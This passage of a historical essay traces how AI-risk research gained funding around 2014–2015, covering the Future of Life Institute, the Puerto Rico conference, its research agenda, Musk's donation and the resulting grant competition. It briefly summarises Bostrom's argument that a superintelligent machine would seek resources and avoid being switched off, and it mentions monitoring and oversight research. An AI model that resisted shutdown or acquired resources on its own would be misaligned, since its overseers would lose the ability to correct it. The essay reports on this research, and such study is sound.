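FLI's main asset was its contacts. Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and the geneticist George Church joined its advisory board, as did Alda and Morgan Freeman, both of whom Tegmark already knew. Members who lived near Boston came to its meetings. None of this appears in a tax filing, so comparing organisations only by budget and staff would miss most of what FLI could do.

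### The warnings of 2014

Some of the public attention came from people close to FLI. On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published an article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, warning that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Wilczek spoke at FLI's launch three weeks later. According to Asaro in *Why Limitless Technology Could Be A Disaster*, Tegmark was one of the guests when the online programme HuffPost Live discussed Hawking's warning.

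Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than humans could end up controlling the future. In his view, almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, so people would need to work out how to control such a machine before anyone built one. The book came out of several years' work at FHI, and is one of the clearest examples of an existing institution's work drawing later attention to AI risk.

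Musk recommended the book on Twitter in early August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing it to "summoning the demon", a phrase that socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) referred to when he made his donation. Hawking told the BBC in December that full AI could end the human race. Musk was already an adviser to CSER before he announced the donation.

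### The AAAI panel's successor

Stanford University announced the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence in December 2014, in the middle of this publicity. Horvitz had proposed the study early in the year, before FLI's launch, and Stanford had accepted in June, so the publicity did not prompt it.

The study corrected a weakness of the AAAI panel, which had no permanent home. Horvitz chose a university because he thought it would be the most stable host for a long programme. Under his plan, a faculty director would run the study, and a standing committee with rotating members would recruit a new panel every five years. Each panel would work for a year and publish a report, and Stanford would keep a public archive. Tom Mitchell, who had been at Asilomar in 2009, joined the first committee.

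Horvitz and his wife, Mary, endowed the study. In his framing memo, Horvitz gave no figure for the endowment and described no research grants. The study could commission reports on AI risk for decades, but a computer scientist could not apply to it for a salary to spend three years on a technical problem.

It also covered much more than AI risk. Loss of control is one of 18 topics in the memo, along with privacy, warfare, employment and neuroscience. Horvitz asked what research would help people understand and address a dangerous superintelligence. This went further than the reassurance his panel had recommended in 2009. But he expected that delays in bringing useful AI to hospitals and roads would probably continue to matter more than the concerns some people had raised. He worried that public anxiety might slow valuable research, and thought studies could calm people by showing that the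 outcomes they feared were infeasible.

### Who went to Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 79 participants and thanks Tallinn for funding the conference alone. It puts the year's spending on conferences, most of it for the one in San Juan, at 5 percent of $2.9 million, or about $145,000. The Singularity Institute had spent about 70 percent as much on its 2007 Summit, so a lack of money for events cannot explain why nothing similar had happened earlier.

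The Summits were open to the public, whereas FLI wanted leading AI researchers at its conference and had well-known colleagues of theirs on the organising committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists 11 committee members, including all three founders of DeepMind, the two researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, and Horvitz and Selman, the co-chairs of the AAAI panel. Nobody on the committee worked for MIRI or FHI.

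The list of people in the group photograph and the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) show that about a dozen participants came from the older organisations MIRI, FHI and CSER. At least ten came from Google and DeepMind, including Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, and the neural network researcher Ilya Sutskever. Most of the rest were academics in computer science, economics, law, philosophy and physics. Mitchell, Selman, Dietterich and Boden, all former members of the AAAI panel, spent three days with people from MIRI and FHI.

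Volunteers did FLI's practical work, and some had learned about the subject from the older organisations. János Kramár had been a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute in the summer of 2010 and had organised two workshops linked to MIRI in Boston in 2014. Another volunteer, Richard Mallah, had a full-time job at a software company.

The organisers kept journalists out and did not make the conference public until it was over, as *Slides online from The Future of AI* notes. The conference used a version of the Chatham House Rule under which nobody could share another person's statements without permission. Researchers could therefore take the idea of dangerous AI seriously for a weekend without newspaper coverage, unlike the AAAI panellists in 2009, whose discussions were reported in the press.

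The programme began with less contentious subjects. Saturday opened with an overview of the conference's four themes and ended with a session on jobs and the economy. On Sunday morning, speakers discussed whether and when anyone would build human-level AI, and the organisers asked them to leave questions about its goals and effects until the afternoon. In the afternoon session, on the intelligence explosion, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the discussion panel with DeepMind's Shane Legg. The last morning covered law and ethics. The schedule left more than two hours free after lunch on both full days for conversation on the beach.

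In his Sunday talk, Selman said that more AI researchers now saw human-level AI approaching but did not agree on what to do about it. He thought the biologists' remedy of 1975 would be hard to copy. Researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomous control. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program that monitors the main one as it runs. He presented these as interesting research opportunities, which is easier to ask of scientists than giving up whole lines of research, as Joy had requested.

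Howie Lempel, who was investigating global catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy, also attended. Open Philanthropy later wrote that the conference had attracted prominent people who had not previously shown interest in AI safety, and that many of them seemed to take it more seriously afterwards. When Open Philanthropy wrote this, it was one of FLI's funders, but it had also been willing to criticise FLI in public.

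### Turning a worry into a list of projects

The conference produced a document listing research that people could begin immediately. Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft, with substantial help from Kramár and Mallah. Horvitz, Selman, Hassabis and Muehlhauser were among those who commented. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) listed the conference and its technical agenda as work its staff had taken part in.

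Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, called their list a natural continuation of the AAAI panel and similar efforts. They divided the computer science into four problems:

- Verification, which the AAAI panel had also recommended, is about meeting formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?").
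- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct a system after it has started to run.

A system can be verified without being valid. A verification theorem states that if the environment satisfies some assumption φ, the system's behaviour will satisfy some requirement ψ. The theorem may be correct and the system still harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ poorly described what people wanted. Russell and his co-authors gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again and again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Nobody can prove the specification itself correct, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

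A second part of the document covered machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. One problem was how to verify a system that repeatedly modifies itself. The obvious method is for the system to prove that its successor's reasoning is reliable, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove this about another system like itself. A few people at MIRI, including the researcher Benja Fallenstein, were already working on self-reference problems of this kind, and the agenda now included them alongside self-driving cars and software bugs.

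The authors argued that the chance that such machines were near only had to be non-negligible to justify a modest investment, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. Even the sceptical AAAI panellists could have accepted this argument in 2009, but they had named no funder for the research they recommended, whereas a donor attended this conference.

### The letter and the donation

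FLI published an open letter with the research document attached. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January with more than 70 signatories, including Horvitz, Russell, Dietterich (by then AAAI's president), DeepMind's founders, Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

The letter recommends research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid "potential pitfalls", but does not mention extinction or superintelligence. A scientist who thought Bostrom's fears absurd could sign it comfortably, so the signatures are weak evidence that AI researchers shared those fears, though they do show that many researchers considered the work respectable. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) counted more than 4,000 signatures by 18 January. AAAI later printed the letter in its magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). By then nearly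 7,000 people had signed, including many of the society's Fellows.

On 15 January Musk announced the $10 million. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes him pointing to all the leading researchers who considered AI safety important: "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M". This cannot be a full account of his motives, since it comes from a press release and he had been alarmed for months before any of them signed. The timing is still informative, because he could have offered this sum to MIRI or FHI after his warnings in August or October, but announced it only after established scientists had endorsed a research agenda and there was a plan for funding it.

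According to CSER (2015), most of the money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy. Galef (2015) gave 22 January as the opening date for applications, a week after the announcement. FLI could hardly have moved so fast without the research document, which it published alongside the call for proposals.

The donation was 56 times what FLI had at the end of 2014, and FLI relied partly on other organisations to handle it. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation managed the donor-advised fund through which FLI made its grants, the same kind of account that Karnofsky had suggested to donors in 2012. Dewey, still employed by FHI, did much of the administrative work for the competition, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Open Philanthropy called the conference's outcome "decisive", but considered an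 all-volunteer organisation somewhat risky and noted that FLI had no public relations professional to handle the press.

The other organisations were larger than FLI, but none was ready to use $10 million itself.

| Organisation, January 2015 | Legal and university home | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Independent charity; founders at MIT, Harvard and Boston University | Volunteers only | $178,919 at the end of 2014 |
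| MIRI | Independent charity | Executive director and at least four researchers | $1.24 million raised in 2014 |
| FHI | University of Oxford | Bostrom, Sandberg, two technical specialists and others | £1.2 million from the Oxford Martin School for 2012–2014 |
| CSER | University of Cambridge | Executive director; first postdoctoral researchers still to come | Seed funding |
| One Hundred Year Study | Stanford University | Faculty director and standing committee | Endowment from the Horvitzes |

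CSER, the newest university centre, had recruited its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the older FHI, where he had managed a research programme. FHI and MIRI had the most researchers, but both had taken years to hire a handful. A competition open to university departments could reach many more people without a specialist institute having to hire them first.

### Larger commitments at the end of 2015

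On 3 December 2015 the University of Cambridge announced a grant of £10 million, or about $15 million, from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, to fund a Centre for the Future of Intelligence for ten years. Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, led the centre, which had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It opened in October 2016, and CSER (2017) described it as a sister organisation. The centre also studied the ethics and social effects of existing AI, so only part of the grant counts as money for AI risk work.

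OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory, followed on 11 December. Its backers, who included Musk, Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business, had committed $1 billion, though the founders said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In March 2024 OpenAI wrote that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together roughly 13 percent of the pledge. Sutskever, who had gone to Puerto Rico as a Google employee, became its research director. Like the Singularity Institute in 2000, OpenAI intended to build advanced AI itself, and it spent most of the money it received on that.

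## The 2015 grant competition and what it left behind

FLI published its call for proposals on 22 January 2015 and announced the winners on 1 July. It chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants, and most of the money went to people in ordinary universities.

### From the call to the first payments

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million for work lasting up to three years. (An RFP, or request for proposals, is a funder's public invitation to apply.) Small teams could apply for project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. Centre grants, of $500,000 to $1.5 million, would pay for new research centres on AI policy and forecasting. The institute expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics.

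Applicants had to be trying to make AI more robust or beneficial rather than more capable. Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants, compared AI researchers to the staff of a nuclear power plant, where one engineer may work on making the reactor more efficient but a safety engineer has to make sure it does not blow up (Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*).

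The Future of Life Institute's *An International Request for Proposals* required no academic credentials, and applicants did not need an institution until the second stage. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, also carried the call, so it could reach researchers who had no contact with MIRI or FHI.

In the first stage, applicants for project grants had until 1 March, 38 days after the call, to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and a CV. In *AI grant results*, Tegmark (2015) reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers picked roughly the strongest quarter, or about 75, and FLI invited those applicants to submit full proposals by 17 May.

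A full proposal could run to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. It needed a detailed budget, a list of the team's other funding and a statement of how the project fitted the applicant's existing research. Outside experts reviewed the proposals in confidence. In late June a panel of scientists met to rank them and adjust their budgets. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then advised the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which held the money, on what to pay. The foundation paid the universities, and the universities paid the researchers. FLI's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives 1 September 2015 for the first payments and 31 August 2018 for the end of the multi-year grants.

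FLI funded about 12 percent of applications, making 37 awards from about 300. It invited 75 or so applicants to submit full proposals, and roughly half of those won funding. The total of 300 overstates interest, because a researcher can write a 300-word summary in an afternoon. The number of full proposals is probably a better guide to how many teams could have started serious work in 2015.

### Conditions on the money

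Musk's $6 million came on the condition that FLI pay out $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy explained why this made it almost impossible to use the whole sum. If the panel had put $1.5 million of the first year's money into three-year projects and $500,000 into one-year projects, $500,000 would have had no recipient in each of the next two years. The panel could not have brought that money forward to fund more work at the start.

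As one solution, many applicants agreed to stretch short projects over a longer period. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy worked on the budgets, and his colleagues later thought that about ten projects would have lost some of their value without his help. FLI also had to issue each multi-year grant as a series of one-year grants. Because researchers formally had money for only a year at a time, they found it harder to plan their hiring and to get their universities to approve those plans.

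FLI limited overheads, which universities add to grants to cover buildings and administration, to 15 percent. American universities usually charge federal agencies far more. Some applicants did not know whether or when they were supposed to negotiate an exception with their institutions.

After the first round, FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, even though it had advertised project grants starting at about that amount. The advice came from the expert reviewers. A professor might therefore have to write a 15-page proposal to win less than the cost of one graduate student.

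Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed in, but some applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were partly responsible, but could not confirm this because it never had the chance to ask those who left.

It also thought the withdrawals might help explain why so few of the winning projects involved deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Only one winning title refers to deep networks, that of a $121,642 project at the Georgia Institute of Technology on recognising when such a network will be wrong. The gap was awkward because deep learning was behind much of the progress in machine perception that had changed researchers' minds about advanced AI.

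### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority in March 2015, while the first applications were under review. Lempel read them with Dario Amodei, by then one of its technical advisers, and they concluded that with $6 million the panel would have to reject several promising projects. In May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the panel's meeting in June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest.

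Open Philanthropy argued that these proposals would otherwise go unfunded because there was no other donor. Musk had capped his contribution from the start, and Open Philanthropy saw little sign that he would raise it. It conceded that some of the projects might have found support elsewhere, but doubted that most would. It also worried that a talented researcher whose good proposal was turned down might never try AI safety again.

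In its 2017 update, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before it offered to contribute. This is plausible, because eight grants of average size, excluding the one large centre, would have cost about $1.16 million. Open Philanthropy added that FLI might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting the other projects' budgets. After a year, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

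For a few months in 2015, the field had more fundable proposals than money. Four years earlier, the Singularity Institute had told Karnofsky the opposite. The shortage of money was modest. FLI gave Open Philanthropy its reviewers' estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. They pointed out that FLI was asking them for money and so had a reason to present the applications favourably. The competition could use about $7 million, but nothing in this account suggests that it could have made good use of the $100 million that applicants requested.

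Amodei also sat on the review panel. He argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy believed those four would probably have failed in the first round without him.

Some of the people running or funding the competition had ties to applicants. Dewey worked at FHI, whose director won the largest award, and was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision. Luke Muehlhauser had left MIRI, which was behind two of the proposals, to work for GiveWell. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, and outside reviewers provided some protection against favouritism. In such a small field, a funder could hardly have found knowledgeable staff with no friends among the applicants.

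### Where the money went

The awards listed in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6,704,830, about 6 percent of the $105 million that the report says applicants requested. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million, so a few grants may have shrunk or ended early. The median award was $125,000. The average was $181,000, or $145,000 without the single grant of $1.5 million.

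| Recipients | Awards | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic laboratories | 27 | $4,139,081 | 62% |
| FHI, MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 5 | $2,126,522 | 32% |
| Effective altruism and rationality organisations | 3 | $319,477 | 5% |
| Independent researchers | 2 | $119,750 | 2% |

Sorting the winners takes some judgement. Owain Evans's Oxford project is in the second row because he worked at FHI. Jacob Steinhardt's summer programme for students appears under Stanford in FLI's list, but the Center for Applied Rationality ran it, so it is in the third row. The first row includes a few people who already knew the AI risk organisations well, including Paul Christiano, who had attended MIRI's workshop in 2012 and was by then at Berkeley, and Stuart Russell, who won the largest project grant, $342,727. Open Philanthropy counted eight grants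 to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, plus two to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme. That also leaves 27 for everyone else, although its categories may not match these rows exactly.

Bostrom received the $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI strategy. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, he said the centre would study the long-term effects of AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas, and the policies that might reduce the risks. This grant accounts for most of the older organisations' share. Universities and academic laboratories received four-fifths of the money outside this grant.

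The same sum could pay for very different amounts of work. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her $49,310, together with $8,700 from FHI, would employ one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. At a university, that amount might cover part of a doctoral student's time.

### Members of the 2009 panel among the winners

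AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names the 25 members of the panel that Horvitz and Selman led. Five of them won grants in 2015, and Peter Stone won one in FLI's second competition in 2018.

| Panel member | University | Subject of the grant | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | Systems that notice unfamiliar situations | $200,000 |
| David Parkes | Harvard | Mechanism design for AI architectures | $200,000 |
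| Bart Selman | Cornell | Computational complexity and the scaling-up of AI | $24,950 |
| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon | Systems that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | AI threats to the financial system | $200,000 |
| Peter Stone (2018) | Texas | Teamwork and moral feedback for robots | $200,000 |

Five of the 2015 winners had been at Asilomar in February 2009. Together they received $824,950, 12 percent of the total. They are the best direct evidence that some scientists were ready to work on AI risk before anyone funded it. All five were established researchers who had discussed the dangers of AI, recommended research and gone back to their departments, then applied when somebody finally offered grants. There may have been more like them on the Asilomar panel, since FLI never published the names of unsuccessful applicants, and panel members who worked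 for companies, such as Horvitz, were outside the institutions it meant to support.

Some of the funded research matched what the panel had wanted. One of its subgroups had called for machines that can explain their reasoning, and Veloso's grant funded work on this. The panel had also recommended work on verification. Alex Aiken at Stanford and André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon, neither of them panel members, won about $300,000 between them for verification projects.

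Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, as saying the programme "fills a gap" in international research funding. Rossi had just won $275,000, and the remark comes from FLI's own press release. But it is consistent with the organisers' view that good candidates for their grants would generally be poor candidates for NSF or DARPA money. If the organisers were right, the 2009 panel members would have struggled to fund the more speculative part of their recommendations from the usual sources.

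We can't infer from the overlap that the same people would have applied in 2009. Most of the 2009 panel doubted that loss of control was a serious prospect, and by 2015 thousands of people had signed a letter that made the subject respectable. Dietterich's position had also changed. As president of AAAI, he told Etopia News (2015) that promoting responsible uses of AI was one of the society's purposes, and he connected the grants with that purpose.

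It is also unclear how much the money changed the recipients' research. A $200,000 grant spread over three years is about $67,000 a year, which would leave a professor most of the week for other research.

### New research or new labels

The organisers foresaw that scientists might describe their usual work as safety research. They called this "fishing for money" and promised to reject such proposals, or to stop funding them if they discovered the problem only later. Open Philanthropy still became more worried about this problem after seeing the first results.

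The summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* show how hard it was to separate AI risk work from ordinary computer science. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, for example, proposed better methods for reasoning about probabilities, such as the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. Exact methods are accurate but too slow for large problems, and approximate ones are fast but usually offer no guarantee about the size of their errors. Ermon wanted fast methods that could also certify their accuracy. These would make self-driving cars safer and might do the same for much more advanced machines, but a computer scientist who had never heard of AI risk could have proposed the same project.

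Dietterich's project, as he described it, required more of a change. Since the 1980s, researchers had used probabilities to represent "known unknowns", possibilities that a system's designers had listed without knowing which would occur. Dietterich wanted a system that could also deal with events nobody had listed. It would first detect that something unexpected had happened, then rule out actions that might be unsafe, and only then choose the most useful of those that remained. If necessary, it would ask a person for help.

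Christiano's project was even closer to the concerns of the older organisations. People could keep an AI system safe by approving each of its decisions, but this becomes slow and expensive as the system takes on more work. Christiano proposed having the system do what it predicted a human overseer would decide if consulted. The prediction might be wrong, and some decisions might be too complex for the overseer to judge. He planned to study both problems.

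Four projects dealt with employment, legal liability or autonomous weapons. Together they received about $400,000, and only a loose definition of AI risk work would include all of them.

In April 2017, halfway through the multi-year grants, Open Philanthropy assessed the projects. Dewey, who had joined its staff by then, thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. It was less impressed by six projects on policy and strategy, and thought some of them would probably have gone ahead anyway. The eight grants to effective altruists had gone to people who would probably have done similar work without them. Open Philanthropy had not examined the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements, and Dewey was assessing a competition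 he had helped to run. Even so, the assessment suggests that not all of the $6.7 million paid for additional AI risk research.

### Papers, workshops and public funders

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits the grantees with more than 40 academic publications in a year and a half. The grants had also paid for 15 workshops and five university courses. Another 33 papers came out in 2017, according to the *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018), though the two counts may overlap. In January 2017 FLI held a two-day workshop for the grantees to present their progress, followed immediately by a larger conference with 146 participants. Many of the grantees had previously had little reason to meet.

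A count of papers does not measure their quality, and Open Philanthropy placed more weight on the competition's effect on other researchers. One grant helped Steinhardt organise a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main conferences in the field. Open Philanthropy also thought the competition had made safety research look more legitimate and prompted people in neighbouring areas to consider what they could contribute.

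Public agencies also showed some interest. An NSF programme director contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. The letter seems to have had more to do with this than the grants did. Nobody is known to have made a similar approach to a government funder after the AAAI panel. Open Philanthropy suspected that a DARPA programme on explainable AI was also connected with the publicity around the grants, but had no specific evidence.

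### The spending and the second round

FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, of which about $2.6 million (89 percent) went to the grantees as first instalments. Very little research can have come of it by December. AI Impacts assumed that the money would take several months to pass through university bureaucracies, and that the grantees spent about $2.5 million of their awards in 2016, $2.1 million in 2017 and the remaining $2.1 million later.

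AI Impacts warned in February 2017 of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when grants supporting both the competition's winners and FHI would run out. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers on these projects would then need a new source of income and might leave the field. AI Impacts also saw an advantage in the timing, because people trained on the projects would be free to join the larger centres that were starting to recruit.

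FLI had planned from the start to hold back $4 million of Musk's donation for whatever looked most promising. It opened a second competition in December 2017, with grants due to start on 1 September 2018, the day after the last first-round grants ended. FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) said that the field had gained many institutions and possible funders since 2015, but that much of the new work was about fairly immediate problems. FLI therefore limited the second round to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at all cognitive tasks.

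The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) counts 181 teams that applied for $47 million. Ten of them, under 6 percent, won a total of $2 million. Demand had fallen since 2015, as one would expect with a narrower subject and other funders available, but FLI turned away a larger share of applicants because it had less to give.

The second round could do little to prevent a sharp drop in funding, since it was less than a third the size of the first. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists only two of the 37 lead researchers from 2015, Ermon and Evans, among the winners. The newcomers included Allan Dafoe's programme on AI governance and Dorsa Sadigh's work at Stanford on learning human preferences. Three and a half years after Musk announced his $10 million, the two rounds had used at most $8 million of it. In 2021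 a different donor, the programmer Vitalik Buterin, funded FLI's next large programme, worth $25 million.

### Who stayed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported that it grew by a third in 2016, with some of its money coming from Bostrom's new centre. FHI closed in 2024. By early 2017, several researchers from MIRI, FHI and FLI had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI. AI Impacts cautioned that these moves increased spending more than research, because the companies paid much more.

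Some of the 2015 winners became leading figures in AI safety. Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. Christiano went to OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 and became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley and continued to work on safe machine learning, and Evans later led a research group on the honesty and alignment of language models. All four were interested in the subject before they applied, so their careers are only weak evidence that the competition brought anyone into the field.

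The winners from ordinary departments would be a better test, but their later work is hard to classify. Detecting unfamiliar inputs, explaining decisions and resisting manipulation have become normal topics in machine learning. A researcher who won a grant for one of them in 2015 could still be working on it without thinking of it as AI risk work, and might have started before FLI existed.

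## The three moments side by side

In April 2000 there were no known jobs in AI risk work. A few people had such jobs by 2009, and perhaps ten people did by the end of 2014. In the table below, "est." marks an estimate and "not known" marks a gap in the record.

| | April 2000 | 2009 | End of 2014 | End of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated organisations | None | Singularity Institute; FHI in part | MIRI, FHI, CSER, FLI | The same four; OpenAI and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence announced in December |
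| Paid AI risk researchers | None known | 2–5, some part-time (est.) | 6–10 (est.) | Not known; 37 teams with new grants |
| Spending in the year | Near zero (est.) | $0.2–0.6 million (est.) | $1.75 million (est.) | $3.3 million (est.) |
| Largest donor | None known | James Martin, about $286,000 to FHI for all subjects (est.); Thiel's gift not known | Oxford Martin School, about £400,000 to FHI (est.) | Elon Musk, $10 million pledged |
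| University homes | None | Oxford | Oxford and Cambridge; Stanford for the One Hundred Year Study | The same three, plus 27 FLI awards to universities and academic laboratories |
| Grants open to outsiders | None known | None known | None known | FLI's competition, $6.7 million over up to three years |
| Position of AAAI | Not known | Panel sceptical about large-scale loss of control | No formal position known | No formal position known; its president signed FLI's open letter |

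The word "dedicated" fits some of these organisations only loosely. At the end of 2014 only MIRI worked on AI alone, while FHI, CSER and FLI were concerned with threats to humanity in general. Some were also very new. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief study of the field from 2015, lists five organisations, including Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, but gives a budget or revenue figure for only two, FHI and MIRI.

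The researcher counts are rough. In an interview on the Oxford Martin School's website, from around the time *Superintelligence* came out, Bostrom guessed that "probably about six people" worldwide were working on how to control a superintelligent machine. This fits the staff lists, since MIRI had at least four researchers in January 2015 and FHI had two technical specialists. Counting Bostrom, Sandberg and a few others who wrote about strategy would bring the total closer to ten.

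The choice of largest donor is also debatable. Thiel gave the Singularity Institute $250,000 in the year before February 2011. If he gave a similar amount in 2009, he probably funded more AI work than Martin did, because most of FHI's research was on other subjects. The Leverhulme Trust's December 2015 grant was larger than Musk's pledge, but only part of it was for AI risk work.

### Farquhar's estimates for 2014 to 2016

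The spending figures for 2014 and 2015 come from Sebastian Farquhar's guest post on the field's funding, which AI Impacts published in February 2017. Farquhar wrote reports for the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the figures came from talking to people in the field. The estimates cover projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field identified as such. Farquhar tried to avoid double counting, for example by listing Bostrom's new strategy centre under FHI even though its money came through FLI.

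The following totals, in millions of dollars, group the same figures by source of growth and count that centre among FLI's grantees. The 2016 column does not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| FHI, without the new centre | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| FLI's grantees | – | 0.13 | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI | – | 0.70 | 1.60 |
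| Others | – | – | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

Farquhar's figures for MIRI are reliable. They are within 1 percent of the expenses listed in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, which gives $947,787 for 2014, $1,652,563 for 2015 and $1,764,736 for 2016.

FHI's spending on AI is harder to estimate because it depends on how much of the institute's work counts as AI safety. Open Philanthropy put FHI's whole budget for 2013 at about £700,000, a little over $1 million, so Farquhar's figure of $800,000 for 2014 implies that about three-quarters of the institute's work was on AI safety. That may be too high, because FHI was also studying risk models in the insurance industry, for which the reinsurance company Amlin paid it £900,000 between 2013 and 2016, according to Sandberg. If only half of FHI's work was on AI, the field's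 total for 2014 falls to about $1.5 million.

The same problem affects Farquhar's 2016 figures for FHI and its new centre, which total $1.2 million. Open Philanthropy (2017) put FHI's expenses in early 2017 at about £1 million a year, or roughly $1.25 million. Farquhar therefore seems to have counted nearly all of FHI's spending, even though FHI had also started working on biosecurity.

The company figures are the least reliable. OpenAI is listed at $150,000 for 2015, enough for half a year's work by one researcher at the assumed cost of $300,000 a year, but its founders announced it only on 11 December. Farquhar thought that a lightly funded researcher who moved from a charity to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, but the average distortion in the spending figures is probably smaller. MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, and its whole budget came to $250,000 for each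 of them, not much less than the $300,000 assumed for companies. Without the companies, the field's spending still rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $5 million in 2016.

Farquhar's count of more than 50 organisations in 2016 looks high, because the total covers about 45 programmes at 30 to 35 organisations. Many of these programmes were single university projects with an FLI grant of less than $100,000 a year.

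The estimates leave out several kinds of work:

- Computer scientists who studied verification, control or transparency for other reasons are missing. Their work might have been useful, but Farquhar had no good way of judging its relevance or finding its cost.
- People working on policy for existing AI are also missing.
- CSER has no entry, although its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in 2015.
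- Volunteers cost nothing, so the people who organised the Puerto Rico conference barely affect the totals.

The first omission could be much larger than everything Farquhar counted. The estimates are best understood as the cost of a small community that thought of itself as working on AI safety, and they are good enough to compare that cost between years.

### A rough figure for 2009

There is no equivalent estimate for 2009, but figures for the Singularity Institute and FHI allow a rough one. The Singularity Institute's gross receipts that year were $631,794, according to an email quoted in Karnofsky's (2011) interview notes. Sandberg reports that FHI received £1.3 million in initial funding from the Oxford Martin School between 2006 and 2012. That averages about £186,000 a year over seven years, or $286,000 at the 2009 exchange rate of roughly $1.54 to the pound.

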